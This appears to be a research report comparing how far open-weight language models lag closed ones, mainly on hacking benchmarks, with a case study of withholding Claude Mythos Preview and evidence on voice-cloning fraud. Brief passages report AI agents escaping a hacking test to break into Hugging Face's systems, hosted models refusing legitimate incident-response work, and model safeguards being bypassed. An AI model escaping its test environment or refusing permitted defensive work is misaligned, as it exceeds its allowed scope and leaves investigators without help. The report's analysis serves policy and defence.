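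AISI summarised the gap for the leading open model as four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It regards the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall in these tests because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show how open or closed models would do against a well-protected company.

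The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, again a gap of four months. The model's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so the gap there was six months.

CAISI combined the results from different benchmarks by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is:

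p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts ability into points so that a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%. This method can place models on one scale even when they have not all taken the same tests, but it assumes that one number describes a model's ability across everything tested.

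Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured that gap using a version of Epoch's index limited to cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released by October 2026, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list GPT-5.4 at 157 in March, GPT-5.5 at 162 in April, and the best closed models at 171 by October. They caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

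### Public tests and private tests

Estimates of the gap differ most by whether model developers could have seen the test questions. Across 17 benchmarks compared in 2026, the best open models were four to six months behind the best closed models on tests with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions.

Questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data by accident. Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known test, which raises its score more than it improves its general ability. If open developers do this more than closed ones, public tests will make the gap look smaller than it is.

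In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private benchmark than on a public one. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but it did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

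Familiarity with the questions may not explain the whole difference. PortBench requires a model to rewrite an entire program in another programming language, which is a different skill from fixing one bug. Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Their owners often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and faulty settings at those companies can make a model perform worse than it should. OpenAI has also had access to much of FrontierMath, a supposedly private mathematics test, which could have helped its closed models.

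The true gap on unfamiliar work is therefore probably longer than four months, but eight to ten may be too high. Experience at work also suggests a longer gap. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks taken from its own work, open models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) gave Moonshot's open Kimi K3 a higher combined score than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but still preferred Fable for their daily work at the research firm SemiAnalysis. They attributed this partly to the software Anthropic has built around the model.

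### Other reasons for the disagreements

Researchers can only test models they can use, so the published gap leaves out models that closed developers have finished but not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Assuming Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, they estimate that another 114 days passed before the release of Fable. Open models were therefore further behind these developers' private models than the release dates suggest. These delays do not affect the substitution lag, which is measured from the announcement.

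Which of two models scores higher can depend on the task. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. On CyberGym, which tests detecting software vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. By these figures, the open model had caught up on finding vulnerabilities but not on exploiting them, which an average of the two scores would hide. AISI and CAISI found a similar weakness when they jointly tested Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on attack tasks.

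Easy tests are also a poor measure of the gap, because when every model gets nearly all the answers right, the remaining differences are mostly chance. On one set of school mathematics problems in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model on most other tests, scored 95.0%.

Results also depend on how hard testers try to get the best performance from a model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5% to 10% without instructions that Z.ai had written for it. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

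The amount of computing allowed for each task can matter much more. Lyptus Research measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human would need to do the tasks it can complete. GPT-5.3 Codex could manage tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus found that task length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress. Lyptus put the open models' lag at 5.7 months also. If open models gain as much from extra computing as GPT-5.3 Codex did, somebody with an older model could in principle make up the whole gap by spending more on each attempt.

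### Whether the gap is narrowing

AISI's two ranges suggest that open models are catching up faster at hacking. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a general gap that had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models need to catch up has halved with each of three eras of language models. For each era, they measured how long open models took to match an early closed leader on tests chosen for that era. In the second era, when models began to reason at length before answering, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the third, when models began to work as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

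The halving depends partly on which closed model starts the third era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, but Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus because experts considered it more reliable in practice. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which is well over half of 8.5 months. Three eras are also very few from which to infer a trend.

In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, however, the gap between closed and open models was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew afterwards on both public and private tests. Epoch's general estimates show no clear change in the gap. It has shrunk for some tasks and periods, but these results do not justify assuming that it will keep shrinking.

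### What people can run at home

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of its research. On average, people therefore wait longer for a model they can run at home than for an open model of any size.

The largest open models are too big to run on a home computer. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, they would take up 500 gigabytes, about 16 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's data-centre processors, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. People who need Kimi K3's capabilities on a home computer will have to wait until a much smaller model matches it.

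People who cannot run a large model themselves can pay a company to run it. AISI estimated that a long hacking attempt using 100 million tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 for the Claude models. The company can watch how a hosted model is used and switch it off, so hardware costs matter most to people who want a powerful model that nobody else controls.

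Running a model on rented processors offers more privacy than using a hosted one, but it requires money and some technical skill. A criminal group or a government agency could meet these requirements more easily than a lone amateur.

### Predicting the lag for one capability

A developer that withholds a language model's new ability can use these averages as a starting point. Based on the evidence from 2025 and 2026, it should expect its lead over open models to last months rather than years, and should plan for the possibility that it will last only four months. AISI treats the gap as a preparation window in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before others have the same ability without the safeguards.

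Replacing a particular closed model takes longer than the average gap whenever that model holds the record for a while. Kimi K2.6 took more than eight months to beat GPT-5's score, even though Epoch's average gap for that period was four months. The average is therefore not a forecast of how soon an open model will match a new closed one.

Developers are also most likely to withhold a model that is unusually far ahead, and the average gap for ordinary releases may understate how long open models take to match such a model. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) judged GLM-5.3 strong enough to build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Closed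 models can also jump ahead again. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's general index, a score that *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as above the earlier trend.

The averages are even less useful for other kinds of AI. Epoch's index covers language models, where open models trailed closed ones by an average of about three months between 2023 and 2025. During the same period, open developers took about 16 months to match Voicebox at voice cloning, but only about one month to produce a usable substitute for GPT-4's image input. A developer predicting the lag for a speech model would learn more from the cost of training it, the available data and the quality of existing open models than from any index of language models.

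An average gap also cannot predict whether open developers will choose to release a withheld function. An index of speech quality would have counted Mistral's and Kyutai's models as substitutes for closed services, even though both companies had left out voice cloning.

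## Claude Mythos Preview and the open model that followed it

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find flaws in software and build working attacks that exploited them, with little human help. The company kept it from the public and gave it to selected organisations that protect important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Less than five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which had some of the same abilities.

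This is the best-documented case of a withheld capability. The main dates are known to within a few days, several groups tested the models, and many of the organisations that received Mythos Preview described what they did with it. People still disagree about whether GLM-5.3 caught up and whether the delay prevented any harm.

### What Anthropic withheld

To attack software, someone must find a vulnerability (a flaw that could let an outsider in) and then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the software's owner never allowed. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found clear support only for the claim about exploits.

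Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) on the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, which draws on about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building. It did especially well on long tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on security puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the entire attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

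Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote that the company had expected the ability to spread to many other models and had limited the release to give trusted defenders a head start. The policy's success therefore depends on what defenders got done before a substitute arrived.

### Closed alternatives

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and anyone could pay to use it. It scored about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Some people concluded that Anthropic was withholding something the public could already buy.

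Epoch AI found two problems with that comparison. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's members received a much stronger version. Many of the tests were also too easy, and both models scored near the maximum. On Epoch AI's index, which includes harder tests, GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead of the trend. After allowing for the 16 days between the two releases, the stronger version of Mythos Preview was about three and a half months of normal progress ahead of GPT-5.5. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true difference could be much smaller.

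OpenAI also had a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. By 14 May, outside tests suggested that it was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). GPT-5.5-Cyber gave more defenders access to this capability, but the general public could not use it because OpenAI requires organisations to register before using its most capable hacking models.

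Anthropic then relaxed its own restriction. On 9 June it released Mythos 5, still only for approved organisations, and Fable 5, a similar model for everyone with extra safeguards. If a request looked dangerous, Fable 5 passed it to an older, weaker model. Somebody found a way round the safeguards, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the US government. The government imposed export controls on both models, and on 12 June Anthropic shut off access to them, as Masnick and Gellis (2026) recount on the technology site Techdirt. Anthropic could cut off every user because it had not released the weights.

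### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

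Paying customers could use GLM-5.3 during the delay, but Z.ai limited the model's most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. The arrangement resembled Glasswing but was much shorter and had a different purpose. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to fix their software, while Z.ai mainly described the delay as time to work on the model.

The value of that work is doubtful once the weights are public. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

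If the GLM-5.3 weights came out two weeks after the announcement, the release date was 28 August. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, put the model under August in a timeline of open models for a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), and wrote in early October that the weights had been out for more than a month. The estimate should therefore be accurate to within about a week.

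The lag depends on which of these models counts as a replacement for Mythos Preview:

| What counts as a replacement | Model | Available | Lag from 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public paid model, close to an early Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 16 days |
| Paid model for registered organisations, about equal in outside tests | GPT-5.5-Cyber | By 14 May | 37 days at most |
| Hosted version of an open developer's model | GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 129 days |
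| Downloadable model with a similar number of working exploits | GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | About 143 days |
| Downloadable model equal on Epoch AI's hacking index | None when GLM-5.3 came out | Not yet | More than 143 days |

Z.ai's delay accounts for only about a tenth of the 143 days. Anthropic's lead over open models came almost entirely from the time other developers needed to build something comparable.

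GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly an open developer can improve one skill. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, released 59 days earlier, and all its gains came from further training. Its score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". The company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but the DeepLearning.AI newsletter's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the surprise was how much better it became at exploiting them.

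GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and, like other large open models, is too big to run on a home computer. Its page still recorded 410,074 downloads in one month. Automated systems often download the same model repeatedly, so the number of users is probably much lower.

### Whether GLM-5.3 caught up

The strongest evidence that GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview is a count of working exploits. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*, an article about Anthropic's warning, that GLM-5.3 built 50 in 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview built 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about ten exploits, so a difference of six could easily be chance. On this test, GLM-5.3 roughly matched the version Anthropic withheld in April.

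Most other comparisons use Mythos 5, and their results differ widely:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit attempts | Build a working exploit | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) |
| CyberGym | Crash a program, given a description of a known flaw | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitBench | Get as far as possible towards running any code in a browser component | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |

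GLM-5.3's narrow win on CyberGym means little. Its lead of 0.7 percentage points amounts to about 11 of the test's 1,507 tasks, and Z.ai ran the test only once, with no time limit. Epoch AI considers CyberGym too easy to separate the best models. The model also receives a description of each flaw, so a high score does not prove that it could find the flaw by itself.

ExploitBench, a harder test, uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It gives credit for up to 16 capabilities on each vulnerability, the hardest of which is running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.3's score is equivalent to gaining about nine of the 16 on average, compared with between 12 and 13 for Mythos 5.

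An average like this may not show whether a model ever completes an attack. When CAISI and AISI tested the open model Kimi K3 in July, it scored 32% on ExploitBench by making partial progress on many attacks, but it did not run arbitrary code on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models did so on an average of 20. Z.ai's table lists Kimi K3 at 32.2%, almost the same as the government result, which is some reason to trust Z.ai's testing.

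Z.ai's table lists the 78.0% score under Fable 5, while the newsletter attributes it to Mythos 5. The score probably reflects Mythos 5's ability, since Fable 5's safeguards would divert many of these requests to a weaker model.

The choice of Anthropic model explains only part of the difference between the near-tie and the wide gap. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. On a set of long simulated attacks designed by the security company Irregular, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs and Mythos Preview 29.2%. If GLM-5.3 had fully matched Mythos Preview, it should also have been fairly close to Mythos 5, but it trailed Mythos 5 by almost 24 points on ExploitBench. Another exploit test, ExploitGym, shows a similar gap. With a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 130 of 869 tasks, compared with 247 and 293 for the two best closed models in Z.ai's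 table. Both closed models also did better in two hours than GLM-5.3 did in six.

Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, which completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Because it never completed the other ten, its average success rate was at most 23% if Irregular ran each scenario equally often. That would be lower than Mythos Preview's 29.2%, but the two rates are comparable only if the scenarios were the same or similarly difficult. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would make it less dependable for both attackers and defenders.

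Fasano and colleagues report that a CAISI assessment published on 17 September found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. This confirms that GLM-5.3 had overtaken Kimi K3, but a ranking among open models does not show whether it had caught up with Mythos Preview. The six-to-seven-month gap that Barry measured suggests that it had not.

GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, the most worrying of Mythos Preview's capabilities, and in one comparison it did so about as often as Mythos Preview. But it had not matched Mythos Preview across the full range of hacking tasks. The exploit result matters more to a defender worried about criminals, who need only one working exploit, while the remaining gap is more relevant to how far a state's hackers could rely on the open model for long operations against well-defended networks.

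### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 major organisations publicly disclosed and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

There seems to be no public count of how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities have been fixed. Companies usually disclose a flaw in their own software once they have a fix, so the surge in disclosures suggests that many were fixed. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use the disclosure to target computers that are still out of date. The number of vulnerabilities found therefore doesn't show how much safer the software became.

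Members' own accounts are mostly favourable. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, although it found no entirely new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported that the best models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped its staff decide which ones to fix. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, said it scanned large amounts of code faster and helped experienced staff reduce false alarms, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

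Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was notably better than earlier tools. But those tools had already searched curl's code very thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find.

Spending may also explain as much of the increase in discoveries as the model does. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, and defenders might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending on older models. The security company Aisle claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in selected code is presumably easier than finding it in a whole program. Even so, Epoch AI could not establish that Mythos Preview found more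 than earlier models would have on the same budget. Mythos Preview had a clearer advantage in checking discoveries, because a model that can build an exploit can prove that a flaw is real, which saves staff from investigating false alarms.

Anthropic could have provided defenders with funding and access without withholding Mythos Preview, by giving Glasswing's members free credits while selling the model to the public. Withholding it added a period in which most attackers lacked the same tool. The value of that period depends on how much those attackers would have done with the model.

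### What attackers did afterwards

Some people had predicted severe consequences if attackers obtained a model like Mythos Preview. In April, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got it. In June, Epoch AI made a more measured forecast that wide access would force organisations to repair flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

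On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert argued that the disaster had not happened and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert thought that openly releasing Mythos Preview itself in April would have accelerated an existing rise in security incidents, but that the world would still have been "more or less fine". Blanco also reported no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by that date.

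Later that month, people disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that the period became known as "Black October". The vulnerabilities included PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. Emergency security teams were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major security incident.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert mostly stood by the earlier argument but admitted to being nervous about it (Lambert, 2026). Lambert conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive, difficult period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, and gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. Lambert also considered Binance weak evidence of a new danger, because thieves have been robbing cryptocurrency companies for years.

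No clear public evidence shows that open models caused Black October. The surge in disclosures could have come from defenders, attackers or both, and by then people could also use closed models that were better at hacking than GLM-5.3. Lambert saw the strain on emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were finding and fixing flaws.

There is better evidence that GLM-5.3 could be used to cause harm. Lambert describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used it to build a working attack on Firefox that could steal files from a user's computer. An attacker would still have needed to get people to visit a malicious website. Mozilla had been searching its code with Mythos Preview months earlier, but this head start had not eliminated every vulnerability that an open model could exploit.

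Criminals and spies were already experimenting too. In the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. GLM-5.3's weights were not yet available, and open-source agents can run on either open or closed models, so the attack may not have used an open model.

The lack of reported attacks in September is weaker evidence than Lambert's first essay suggested. Five weeks is a short time for an attacker to plan and carry out an attack and for the victim to discover it and trace it to a particular model. Victims often take months to notice an intrusion, and investigators may never learn which software the attacker used.

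Lambert's claim about April also assumes that the repairs made under Glasswing made little difference. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent almost five months searching for flaws with Mythos Preview and other new models. If attackers had received Mythos Preview's weights in April, they would have faced software without any of those repairs, so a calm September does not by itself show that an April release would have been harmless. The calm also does not prove that Glasswing worked, since September might have been just as quiet without it. Determining whether the repairs mattered would require knowing which vulnerabilities defenders fixed and whether GLM-5.3 could have exploited them.

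Wiblin later reconsidered as well. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* (Wiblin), the answer is "I'm 50/50 on that".

### The case for giving every defender access

Anthropic's approach helps the organisations it selects, while everyone else has to use weaker tools or wait for those organisations to repair shared software. Z.ai argued that the technology should be as widely available to defenders as it is to attackers, and that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, over 1,000 of which were critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Z.ai also launched a service that scans open-source projects for flaws.

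Z.ai and Anthropic could each have offered that service without releasing any weights. The experience of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, provides a stronger reason for open weights. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the company investigated, leading American models refused to help because of their safeguards, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Investigators have to handle malicious code, and a cautious hosted model may be unable to tell them from attackers. With an open model, they don't need a provider's permission and can keep sensitive evidence on their own computers.

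An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argued for the same policy on more pessimistic grounds. It predicted that everyone would eventually be able to run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It concluded that governments should concentrate on making their own and private companies' systems more secure. Anthropic also expected the capability to spread, so the disagreement is about whether a few months' delay is worth having. The delay is more useful to defenders who can find and repair flaws quickly. It does little for small organisations that rarely update their software, even if they have access to a good model.

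All the companies in this debate have something to sell. Restricting Mythos Preview may have protected the public, but it also advertised the model's power and brought Anthropic closer to large customers. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat such announcements and their supporting documents as advertising to customers and investors. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 also concerned a cheaper competitor. OpenAI was selling closed models when its president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after Z.ai's announcement that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Aisle, which questions how special Mythos Preview is, sells its own AI security tools, and in June it claimed to have beaten Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*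 (2026).

Z.ai had similar incentives. When it said its model was too dangerous to release immediately, it also told investors that it was catching up with Anthropic. Its shares rose more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, though they fell 3.6% on the day it announced GLM-5.3.

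## Evidence on whether withholding voice models reduced misuse

Meta withheld Voicebox to prevent misuse, and Microsoft probably withheld VALL-E for the same reason. Withholding the models worked if it led to less voice-cloning fraud than releasing them would have. That depends on the marginal risk of a release, which is the harm it would have added beyond what people could already do with other tools. Nobody can measure this directly, because neither company released its model. The available evidence is indirect, and much of it is poor.

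### Official figures and surveys

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) gives the most detailed official count. In 2025 the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion total given in PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*.

Only a small part of the $893 million clearly involved cloned voices. Victims lost just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Investment scams accounted for $632 million, but those criminals use AI in several ways, including fake celebrity videos and chatbots that hold thousands of conversations. Another $30 million went to fraudsters who posed as a boss or supplier to get paid, some with cloned voices and some with AI-written emails. The figures therefore can't show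 whether voice cloning cost victims a few million dollars or several hundred million.

The count also depends on victims knowing that a scammer used AI. Investment scams of all kinds cost more than $8 billion, and the FBI takes the gap between that sum and $632 million as proof that many victims don't notice the AI. That may be true, but the gap could also exist because most of these scammers didn't use AI.

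Victims can also mistake a human impersonator for a voice clone. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) recounts Philadelphia lawyer Gary Schildhorn's 2023 testimony to a Senate panel. A caller posing as his son said in tears that he had been in a car accident with a pregnant woman and was in jail. Schildhorn was about to wire money when his real son called. The caller may well have used a clone, but scammers used this trick long before AI, and a sobbing stranger on the phone can pass for a relative.

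Trends in reported fraud are also hard to interpret. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, recorded $3.5 billion in losses to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, but it published no separate figure for cloned voices. The FTC and FBI also report different growth rates for similar crimes. Between 2024 and 2025, losses to people posing as government officials rose by about 17% in the FTC's figures and by 97% in the FBI's.

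A more serious problem is that the FBI has no comparable AI figures for 2023 or 2024. Withholding Voicebox could have made the most difference between June 2023, when Meta announced it, and October 2024, when the open model F5-TTS roughly matched it. The FBI's data therefore start after that period, and there is no earlier year to compare them with.

In April 2023, two months before Meta announced Voicebox, the security company McAfee surveyed 7,054 adults in seven countries. 10% said they had personally encountered an AI voice scam, and another 15% said it had happened to someone they knew. In a 2024 survey for Starling Bank, 28% of British adults thought a voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year. The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, so they don't show that these scams became more common. Respondents also couldn't reliably tell whether a voice was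 cloned, and McAfee sells protection against scams.

### Incidents where the tool is known

The best-documented case is a robocall that imitated President Biden. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received the call, in which Biden's voice told them to save their votes for the November election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician, Paul Carpenter, $150 to make the recording. Carpenter said the job took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1.

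Carpenter used ElevenLabs, the hosted service. The security company Pindrop traced the audio to ElevenLabs within days, and ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible. The Federal Communications Commission later fined Kramer $6 million, though a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

Carpenter could have downloaded XTTS or OpenVoice for free, but he chose a service that required almost no skill. Withholding VALL-E and Voicebox did not hinder him.

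In most other prominent cases, nobody has publicly identified the tool:

| Date | Incident | Tool | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | A caller imitating a chief executive obtains €220,000 from a British energy company | Unknown | Unknown |
| January 2023 | Users of the forum 4chan post abusive clips in celebrities' voices | ElevenLabs | Hosted service |
| January 2024 | Robocall imitating President Biden | ElevenLabs | Hosted service |
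| Early 2024 | A fake video meeting costs the engineering company Arup about $25 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mid-2025 | Someone imitates Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in voice messages to officials | Unknown | Unknown |
| August 2025 | Misuse of VibeVoice, which Microsoft did not describe | VibeVoice | Open-weight model |

The table doesn't show that criminals prefer hosted services, because the use of a hosted service is easier to confirm. ElevenLabs has customer records and software for recognising its own audio, so investigators can confirm that someone used it. A person who runs an open model at home leaves no account to find. Some of the unknown tools may therefore have been open models, and there is no good way to estimate how many. VibeVoice appears in the table only because Microsoft chose to announce that people had misused it.

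The 2019 case came almost four years before VALL-E. The company's insurer believed that the caller had used AI, although nobody proved it. If the insurer was right, criminals had already stolen a large sum with much cruder voice cloning.

### Consent checks in commercial products

A hosted service can check that speakers agree to have their voices cloned. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* summarises a March 2025 test of such checks at Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It finds that four of the six companies fail to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

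IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that the testers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked only for a ticked box or a similar declaration that the user had the right to clone the voice. Resemble AI required a live recording, but NBC Miami reports that the testers got past this by playing a recording from a computer. Counting Resemble AI, five of the six products had checks that were easy to bypass, which matches the count in Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*.

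Descript had the strongest check. It required the user to record a specific consent statement, which is hard to fake without a clone of the speaker's voice from another service. Four of the other products would have made such a clone for anyone who ticked a box. Someone could therefore use a laxer product to get past a strict company's check, and a good open model would presumably work just as well.

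Claburn reports in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name and an email address to open an account. Identifying customers more reliably might deter misuse even when a consent check fails.

At least one company's checks were still weak more than a year later. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) asked US authorities to act against Speechify. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared the complaint and tested the product. By then Speechify asked users to read a script aloud, but its software accepted a recording of any other words. Users could also skip the script by uploading an audio clip as short as five seconds.

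The students got Speechify's voices to read several well-known scam scripts, including a call from a weeping grandchild who needs $5,000 for bail. They also cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it repeat the New Hampshire robocall word for word. This advocacy document argues one side of a legal case, but the tests are simple enough for anyone to repeat.

The complaint's claim that false accounts leave no digital trail is too strong. Speechify included voice cloning only in its paid Studio plans, starting at $19 a month, and a payment usually leaves some trace unless the card is stolen. Neither test measured how quickly the companies detect fraud and close accounts. ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the Biden robocall, but only after thousands of people had received the call.

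These results suggest that withholding Voicebox had a smaller benefit. In 2025, a fraudster could clone a voice by buying a cheap subscription and making a false declaration. The Consumer Reports study's author accepted that free open-source cloners complicate the case for company safeguards. They complicate the case for withholding a model in a similar way.

### Whether listeners can tell the difference

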